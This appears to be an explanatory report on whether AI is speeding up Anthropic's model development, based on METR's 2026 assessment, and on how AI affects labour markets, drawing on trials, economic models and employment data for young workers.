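METR tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, rather than building up an estimate from individual tasks. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 on the work, with access to scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

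The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models. With those models included, a brief jump at a single release is a less likely explanation for the faster rise.

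The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

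METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the figure. If the pace doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI alone made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more.

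Attributing a change in trend to one cause is hard because companies change several things at once. Epoch AI found that the capabilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose two to three times as fast as those of earlier models. But around the same time, developers had also begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. A new training method could speed up progress for a year even if no researcher used AI.

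Outsiders can't check METR's central judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could say where the redactions mattered, reached its own conclusions, and took no payment for the work. But readers who trust only the published evidence have just the benchmark index, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a good reason to be less confident than METR.

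Small differences in the estimate can have large consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the rate of progress. In August, the company said publicly that the speedup had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put it just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for doubled progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

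### Do the two kinds of estimate agree?

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is consistent with overall progress being about twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster algorithms would have to improve for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast. If they used to account for half of progress, for example, they would have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

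Finding better algorithms in turn requires both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate takes a ninefold researcher uplift, because √9 is 3. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Her figure is close to the staff's 12, but this is weak support for either. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and METR gave the polls little weight because people answered them by clicking an emoji, without much thought. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Even a smaller claim would be strong. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means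 AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour.

The same steps apply to Kwa's estimate. If research on algorithms is 1.8 times as fast, and algorithms account for half to two thirds of progress, overall progress is about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's figure for the part due to AI is 1.8. The code data are from the spring and METR's assessment is from October, so Anthropic's newer models could account for the gap. AI's help with work other than coding, or an error in either estimate, could also account for it. Given this uncertainty, the two results are compatible.

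Estimates built up from tasks and measurements of the overall pace are likely to go wrong in different ways. An estimate built up from tasks can miss time spent waiting for computing power, or count code that nobody needed. It also leaves out the value of experiments that nobody would have tried by hand, unless someone works out what the results were worth. Measuring the overall pace captures all of these effects if they show up in the models' scores. But it requires a guess about how fast progress would have been without AI, and it covers only what benchmarks can grade. METR doesn't know how far Anthropic's gains extend to open-ended work.

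Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speedup in Google DeepMind's progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Meanwhile, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. AI can therefore write much more of a lab's code without visibly changing its rate of progress, which is a reason to be careful with Kwa's inference.

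In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Things may have changed since the October report, as Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The lab also has more reason to be cautious in a safety report than its chief has in an interview.

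But both statements could be true even without any change. If each advance takes more work than the last, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. In that case, Google would fall behind its old trend if its researchers had to stop using AI, even though its index shows no acceleration.

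## Why can the effect on a whole labour market differ from the effect in a trial?

Suppose each freelance translator in a city earns $4,400 a month. Researchers pick half of them at random and give them AI. Six months later, those with AI earn $4,800 and the others earn $4,000. The researchers correctly measure a gap of 20%, but translators as a group earn no more than before, because those with AI took $400 of work a month from each of the others. If every translator gets AI, none has an advantage over the others, and average earnings may stay at $4,400.

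Concluding from the trial that AI would raise everyone's earnings by 20% requires assuming that giving AI to one translator doesn't affect what another earns. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference", and it is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, point out that the usual way of analysing trials treats every policy like a drug that affects only the people who take it. That is reasonable for a blood pressure pill, but much less so for a tool that changes how much work people can offer and at what price.

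### Job seekers who overtook one another

A French experiment measured this kind of interference directly. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied intensive job-search help for young graduates who had spent at least six months looking for work. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Within each area, they then randomly chose who got the offer.

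After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than their neighbours without an offer. In an ordinary trial, researchers would have compared only these two groups and concluded that the help worked. But the neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas where nobody got help. Compared with people in those areas, people with an offer were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job. According to a 2013 summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, even the gap between neighbours had disappeared after 12 months. In the most competitive job markets, the people without an offer were 7.7 points worse off.

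The evidence for displacement is not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level. If displacement occurred, we would also expect people without an offer to do worse where more of their neighbours had one. Crépon and colleagues could not detect this pattern, perhaps because they had too little data. They also cite studies of a British youth programme and an online job marketplace that found little or no displacement.

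Job-search help doesn't create vacancies, at least in the short run, so someone who receives it can easily take a job that another job seeker would have got. AI, however, also lets people produce more, which can lower prices and bring in new orders. Displacement should therefore be weaker with AI than with job-search help wherever clients respond strongly to price.

Researchers could in principle copy the French design by treating each language pair as a separate market, since someone who translates Polish can't take over Japanese contracts. They would give AI to none of the translators in some pairs, half in others and all in the rest. But anyone can buy an AI subscription, so it would be very hard to keep a whole market without AI.

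### What happens once wages adjust

Interference can also work through wages. Heckman and colleagues used a model of the mid-1980s US economy to simulate a $500 increase in college tuition subsidies. College attendance rose by 5.3% when they held wages fixed, but by only 0.46% when they let wages adjust. More graduates would mean lower pay for graduates, and people who foresee this have less reason to enrol.

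These figures come from a model, so they depend on its assumptions. When Heckman and colleagues assumed that people don't look ahead, the short-run effect was much closer to 5.3%. The policy also affected people who never took the subsidy. In a simulation with a much larger subsidy, workers without a degree became scarcer and their wages rose, although higher taxes cancelled out the gain.

The same thing could happen with AI skills. Suppose a pilot course teaches 50 translators to revise AI drafts, and they then earn 30% more. Part of that gain may exist only because few people can do this work well. If a government then puts 50,000 translators through the course, revisers will no longer be scarce and the gain will shrink, even if the teaching is just as good.

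### How much more do clients buy when prices fall?

The elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simple model in which competition forces firms to pass on all their savings. If output per worker rises by a factor *a* and wages stay the same, the price falls to 1/*a* of its old level. With a constant elasticity, sales rise by a factor of *a*^*e*. Each worker now produces *a* times as much, so employment changes by a factor of *a*^*e* ÷ *a*, or *a*^(*e* − 1).

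If AI raises output per worker by 25%, then *a* is 1.25 and the price falls by 20%.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% |
| 2 | +56% | +25% |
| 5 | +205% | +144% |

A trial that measured the 25% perfectly would fit every row of this table.

An elasticity of 5 would be very high for a whole industry but is plausible for a single firm, because a firm that cuts its price can win customers from its rivals. Suppose a trade has 100 agencies with ten translators each, and an overall elasticity of 0.5. The first agency to adopt AI faces an elasticity of 5. AI lets it cut its price by 20%, which triples its sales and leads it to hire 14 more translators, for a total of 24.

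Then the other 99 agencies adopt AI and match the price. The first agency loses its advantage, and clients buy only 12% more translation in total than at the start. The trade now needs 894 translators, about nine per agency, instead of 1,000. Anyone who studied only the first agency in its first year would have been wrong about the direction of the effect on jobs across the trade.

The model's assumptions also affect the result. If wages make up only 60% of an agency's costs, and its other costs stay the same, the price falls by 12% instead of 20%. With an elasticity of 2, employment then rises by about 3% instead of 25%. If the agencies don't compete and keep the savings as profit, clients have no reason to order more, and employment falls by 20%.

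The elasticity of demand for an industry's product can change over time. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew strongly. The broadwoven textile industry still had over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but by 2011 it had 16,000. Trade explains some of this decline, but Bessen attributes most of the fall in employment in such industries since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. When cloth was expensive, many people wanted more than they could afford, so each price cut raised sales a lot. Once most people had enough cloth, further price cuts added few sales.

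Lower prices would probably increase demand for some kinds of translation much more than for others. Few companies pay to translate all their customer reviews, so a lower price could bring in a lot of new work. But the number of court hearings that need an interpreter hardly depends on what interpreters charge.

Bessen's formula also assumes that people still do the work and that AI makes each of them more productive. He argues that technology has rarely replaced workers completely. But if clients get finished translations straight from a chatbot, the amount of translation could grow tenfold while translators' employment falls.

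### Why the first adopters give a misleading picture

Even without competition between firms, early results can be a poor guide to later ones. The company Opower sent households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours', and tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million US households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used the first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the energy savings in the next 101. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, even after adjusting for differences between the households. That is a large error for a programme that press reports credited with savings of around 2%.

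Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were quicker to join, and their customers also responded more. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy and had the most to save. It makes sense to start where a programme will do the most good, but as a result, ten well-run trials in different parts of the country were not enough to predict the average effect elsewhere.

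Lee writes that AI follows the same pattern, and that firms adopt it where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest obstacles. An agency with orderly glossaries and its old contracts in one searchable folder will probably adopt AI sooner, and benefit more from it, than one with paper files.

*The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) gives further reasons why effects tend to shrink when a programme grows. If many teams test similar ideas, the team with the most impressive result has probably had some luck, and others copy its programme. Researchers on a tight budget may also recruit people who expect to benefit, because such people will take part for less money. METR's second trial had the opposite problem, since the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to join.

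Something that was plentiful in a trial can also become scarce when the programme expands. Smaller classes improved results in an experiment in Tennessee. When California cut class sizes across the state, it had to hire many inexperienced teachers, and the benefits were much smaller than in Tennessee. A trial of AI drafting might give each translator an excellent reviser, but there may not be enough excellent revisers for the whole trade.

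Opower's later sites got much the same reports as the earlier ones, but an agency that adopts AI in 2027 will get a better model than one that adopted it in 2025, and can copy what worked for others. The effect of AI could therefore grow as it spreads, even if later adopters are less suited to it.

### Why adoption takes time

AT&T, the US telephone company, took nearly a century to fully automate its operators' work. AI doesn't need new wiring in every town, so it should spread much faster, but several things can still slow it down.

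One reason is that an agency may have to reorganise before instant drafts are much use to it. If it is short of revisers, it may have to retrain some of its drafters and change how it pays them. Another reason is liability. If a draft reverses the meaning of a clause and this costs a client $200,000, the client will want the agency to pay, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. The agency's insurer may therefore insist that a person checks every contract.

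Trust also takes time to build. By the earlier calculation, an agency would need to see 299 acceptable drafts in a row to be confident that fewer than 1% are unacceptable. At 250 contracts a year, that would take more than 14 months, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

The speed of adoption affects who loses out. Suppose our trade needs 106 fewer translators, and 3% of all its translators retire or change careers each year. If adoption takes four years, the agencies can shrink without dismissing anyone, as long as they hire nobody new. The people who lose out are then those who would have become translators, and a survey of current translators would not include them. If adoption takes one year, about 76 translators lose their jobs.

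### What happens to the rest of the job?

When AI takes over part of a job, the remaining work can become either more or less valuable. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two groups of US clerks whose routine tasks were suited to computers.

| 1980 to 2018 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
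| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the simple bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with harder problems. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the tasks that required training, such as working out prices, and left counting and stocking. Many more people could do that job, so pay fell.

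They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, measuring the expertise a task needs by how specialised the words in its description are. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%, while employment tended to fall.

Changes in demand could explain some of this. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks because each one now does more work and companies don't need more accounts. The growth of online shopping must also have created many jobs for inventory clerks, however their tasks changed. But greater demand alone would normally raise pay, so it can't explain why inventory clerks' pay fell.

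The effect on translators' jobs and pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI drafts routine text and translators spend their time on disputed legal terms, there may be fewer translators with better pay. If AI handles the legal terms and translators fix page layouts, far more people could do the job, and it would pay less. An exposure score could be the same in both cases.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give another reason why partial automation can raise pay. In their model, the value of a worker's output is the qualities of her tasks multiplied together, so one bad task spoils the whole product. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a translator splits her day equally between drafting and revising, and the quality of each equals the share of the day she spends on it. The value of her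 work is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If AI takes over drafting at the same quality as hers, 0.5, she can revise all day, and the value doubles to 0.5 × 1, or 0.5.

Whether the translator gets any of that gain depends on how many other people can revise. But Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which simply add up the tasks AI could do, will overstate displacement for work like hers. Their argument applies only while some of the work still needs a person, because if AI can also revise, she has no task left to spend her time on.

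An average for an occupation can also hide large differences within it. Freund and Mann (2025) find that in highly exposed office jobs, workers who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those good at coordination or dealing with customers stay and earn more.

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) explains that even the effect on inequality can depend on where a trial takes place. Suppose a translator's output is her drafting skill multiplied by her skill with clients. A firm that hires people of similar overall ability might employ one translator who scores 9 for drafting and 4 for clients, and another who scores 4 for drafting and 9 for clients. Both then produce 36. If AI brings everyone's drafting up to 9, the first still produces 36 but the second produces 81, so a trial in this firm would show that AI creates inequality.

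Across the whole trade, though, people who are good at one skill may tend to be good at the other. A translator with skills of 9 and 9 produces 81, and one with skills of 4 and 4 produces 16. With AI, the first still produces 81 but the second produces 36, so the gap narrows.

### Where do new jobs come from?

A trial starts with a list of existing tasks, so it can't measure work that nobody does yet. Over several decades, such work can come to employ many people. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and three colleagues, who found that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. New work pays more than existing work for similar people, especially when it comes from new technology. This premium fades as more people learn the skills.

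These findings give some reason to expect that AI will create jobs too, but new kinds of work have appeared slowly in the past. The share took more than 40 years to reach 18%, growing by less than half a percentage point a year. If AI displaced 5% of workers in three years, new kinds of work would have to appear about four times as fast to employ as many people. Existing occupations could also employ some of the displaced workers, as they have in the past.

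The new jobs also tend to go to people other than those who lost work. Workers under 30 and those with more education are the most likely to get them. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers. They also cite evidence that working-class living standards did not begin to rise until five decades into the Industrial Revolution. New work has not fully made up for automation in recent decades. The share of US national income that goes to workers has fallen by 10% since the early 2000s.

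### What if AI can do the new jobs as well?

People who expect the labour market to adjust base this on past technologies, each of which took over some tasks and left others to people. But AI may be different. Autor and Thompson point out that earlier machines could only follow rules someone had written down, whereas AI can learn from examples. It may therefore learn skills that people have but can't explain, including those that new jobs require.

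People who do the tasks AI does badly may be in great demand, because those tasks hold back the rest of production. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which this protection doesn't last, because the more a task holds back production, the more profitable it is to use machines for it. If machines' productivity at every task keeps growing without limit as they get more data, the economy in the model becomes fully automated in the long run, even if no task can substitute for another. The model doesn't predict when this would happen, and a sceptic can reject the assumption of unlimited productivity growth.

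High pay in the jobs that remain after automation would not show that workers as a whole were doing well. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how total income from work can collapse while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs that each pay $60,000. If AI eliminates 98 of them and pay in the other two rises to $600,000 each, average pay per job rises tenfold, but total pay falls by 80%.

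This is consistent with Gans and Goldfarb, whose result is about partial automation. The two sides disagree about whether automation will stay partial. Those who expect adjustment assume there will always be enough tasks, including new ones, that people can do better or more cheaply than AI. Their opponents expect AI to learn new tasks at least as fast as people can.

AI could be better than people at everything without putting them all out of work. If computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use it where AI's advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. But the price of AI would limit what those people could earn. If AI can translate and check a contract for $20, a translator can't charge much more for the same result, unless the client wants a person or the law requires one. Some people will surely keep paying for human teachers, musicians and carers, but it is much less clear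 that this would provide enough well-paid work for everyone else.

Automation is clearly partial for now, since even the best system on the Remote Labor Index fails on more than half the projects. The way labour markets adjusted to past automation is therefore a reasonable guide to the next year or two in most occupations. It becomes a worse guide as AI gets closer to doing whole jobs, and as Lee notes, methods based on past data are least reliable when the set of tasks and occupations is changing.

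Researchers could test the disputed premise by measuring how long it takes before AI can do new kinds of work. They could collect new job titles as employers begin to advertise them, write realistic tasks for each, and test the best AI systems on those tasks every six months. If AI usually takes ten years to become good at a new job, people have time to train for it and build a career, but if it takes one year, most people would still be in training when the job disappeared.

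## What do employment data show, and do they match the task results?

Nobody can observe what the labour market of 2026 would look like without AI, so economists compare groups that AI should affect to different degrees. Most studies compare occupations with high and low exposure scores, or firms that have and haven't adopted AI, and check whether employment in the two groups diverged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If employment fell by 10% among translators and rose by 10% among home health aides, the gap is 20 percentage points. AI explains the whole gap only if employment in both occupations would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

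### How many jobs does a gap represent?

Even when that assumption is true, the gap doesn't show how many jobs AI has eliminated. Suppose a town had 1,000 translators and 1,000 home health aides in 2022, and now has 900 translators and 1,100 aides.

| Without AI | What AI did | Effect on total employment |
|---|---|---|
| Both occupations would have grown to 1,100 | Eliminated 200 translation jobs | 200 fewer jobs |
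| Both would have stayed at 1,000 | Led 100 translators to become aides | No change |
| Both would have shrunk to 900 | Made some residents richer, and they hired 200 more aides | 200 more jobs |

The employment figures are identical in all three cases. AI could also shrink both occupations by 10%, and comparing them would then show no gap. Comparisons between firms have the same limitation, because a firm with AI may grow by taking customers from one without it. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

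### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports the best-known employment gap, using records from the US payroll company ADP. The study follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. After November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

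The total number of 22- to 25-year-olds working at these firms fell by only about 2%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) puts this age group at 7.4% of employment in a similar ADP sample, with 57% of them in the exposed occupations. If AI caused the whole 21-point gap by eliminating jobs in those occupations, the loss would be about 0.9% of all employment in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21). A loss that small is easy to miss when total employment grew by 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement.

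Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* found a similar pattern. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary, the difference in unemployment between exposed and other workers was small and statistically insignificant. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14%, but this result was only marginally significant.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, covers permanent contracts in France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and interpreters, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations.

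Canadian data show the opposite pattern. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" in labour force surveys up to August 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring. For people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could most easily replace people.

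This is weaker evidence against an AI effect than it seems, because the less exposed jobs had other problems. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, finds that vacancies for entry-level jobs such as cashiers and shelf stockers fell more sharply than vacancies elsewhere. If a weak retail sector reduces hiring in less exposed jobs by as much as AI reduces it in more exposed ones, comparing the two groups will show no difference. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, says that tariffs and immigration also make AI's effect hard to isolate. Meanwhile, the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find a job.

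### Did firms that adopted AI hire fewer people?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so it helps to check whether the decline happened at the firms that use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Earnings and hours changed almost identically for workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

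Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. Bergeaud and colleagues similarly found no significant difference in total employment between French firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms.

The Danish result is the best evidence against attributing the gap for young workers to AI, but it has some weaknesses. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to encourage it, so the comparison is between workplaces with more AI use and workplaces with less. AI can also reduce hiring at a firm that doesn't use it. For example, a translation agency without AI loses orders when its clients start using AI to translate their own leaflets.

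According to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. They identified adopters from job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements measure the use of general tools like chatbots. But a firm that hires specialists to build AI into its work may automate far more than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot, so both studies' results could be right.

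### Why can hiring fall without layoffs?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the US gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their employer, whether by choice or not, and their departure rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations. An Irish government report covered by Gizmodo also found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring.

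Hiring less is usually the easiest way for a firm to shrink. Suppose an agency employs 100 translators, and 20 leave and 20 join each year. To shrink by 10%, it can hire 10 people this year instead of 20. It pays no severance, keeps the people who know its clients, and can hire more again if AI works less well than expected. Staff falls by only a tenth, but hiring falls by half, which hurts beginners most because they need someone to hire them.

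Hiring also falls when fewer people leave. In France, the number of 21- to 29-year-olds whose permanent contracts ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. If our agency's hires fall by 28%, from 20 to 14.4, and its leavers fall by 23%, from 20 to 15.4, it shrinks by only one translator a year. So the 75,000 fewer hires in France don't mean that 75,000 jobs were lost. It isn't clear whether hiring or departures fell first, because people also leave less often when few other firms are hiring.

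Companies attribute some layoffs to AI. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026, less than 0.1% of US employment. Companies choose which reason to give, and critics have accused some of using AI as a scapegoat. A firm that overexpanded or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient.

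Counts of announced layoffs can also be too low, because they omit layoffs at firms that don't mention AI and jobs that firms decide not to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that exposed graduates were laid off more often. But since the share of young workers leaving their jobs has fallen, layoffs can't explain the gap in the ADP data.

### Could something other than AI explain the gap?

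The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that job advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April of that year and then fell sharply. They argue that employment fell later because firms had stopped replacing people who left.

The timing is good evidence that AI did not start the slowdown, but it explains the gap in 2026 less convincingly. Almost everyone who was aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026, so the gap now depends on whom firms have hired since. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI was still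 about 18% lower relative to the least exposed fifth. However, their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Among young workers in the ADP data, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by about November 2022, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position before the pandemic. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. Over-hiring could still matter a lot for programmers. In Canada, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5% in 2022 and 1.9% in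 2026.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who would rarely meet the colleagues they need to learn from. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in the junior share of hiring in AI-exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the same measure of remote work, their 18% estimate fell only to 15%. They suggest the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

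Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the estimated fall to 9%. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8%, with a 95% range from a 19% fall to a 3% rise. It is hard to know whether adjusting for education improves the estimate. If the pandemic harmed graduates' education, the unadjusted estimate includes a decline that AI did not cause. But if AI is best at replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The groups also overlap little in education, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

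The ADP sample may exaggerate the gap because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national household survey. The survey's 95% range ran from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Some young people may therefore have found exposed jobs in schools and hospitals instead of at the firms in the ADP sample.

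### Automating use and assisting use

The best evidence that AI caused some of the gap comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automating, when people hand over a whole task, or assisting, when they work through it with the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that young people's employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations with a larger share of automating use, but found no clear relationship with assisting use.

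Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations while holding the other kinds of use constant. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 was about ten percentage points lower. This relationship weakened with age. Occupations with more assisting use had slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic boom would not obviously produce this pattern. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations also fell most steeply in the states that use Claude the most.

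There are other possible explanations. The usage data come from 2025 and 2026, after much of the gap had opened, so some firms may have turned to Claude because they had already stopped hiring juniors. Tasks that people can hand over completely to AI may also be easy to send abroad or automate with ordinary software. Claude's users may not be typical of workers in their occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call all their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

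### Signs of transformation in the wider economy

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The Lab defines transformation as explosive growth driven by AI, in which machines replace labour so well that investing in more machines is enough to keep the economy growing. AI could eliminate many jobs without bringing the economy close to that kind of growth.

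A "strong" rating doesn't mean that AI caused the change. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, one of the two indicators rated strong, was rising long before ChatGPT. Computing equipment's share of business equipment, rated mild, has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital don't explain, is in line with recent years.

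Some industries may show changes sooner. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that in both France and the United States, employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years while the industry's value added has risen. We would expect this if AI made programmers more productive, but the data would look similar if firms were cutting staff they had never needed. Falling demand for software would not explain the combination.

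### Do jobs change most where AI scores best?

These studies all rank occupations by ratings of exposure to AI or records of its use, not by how well AI performs on tests of their work. Results for individual occupations loosely match the test scores. Employment of young software developers, whose work AI does well, has fallen substantially, while employment of young home health aides has risen.

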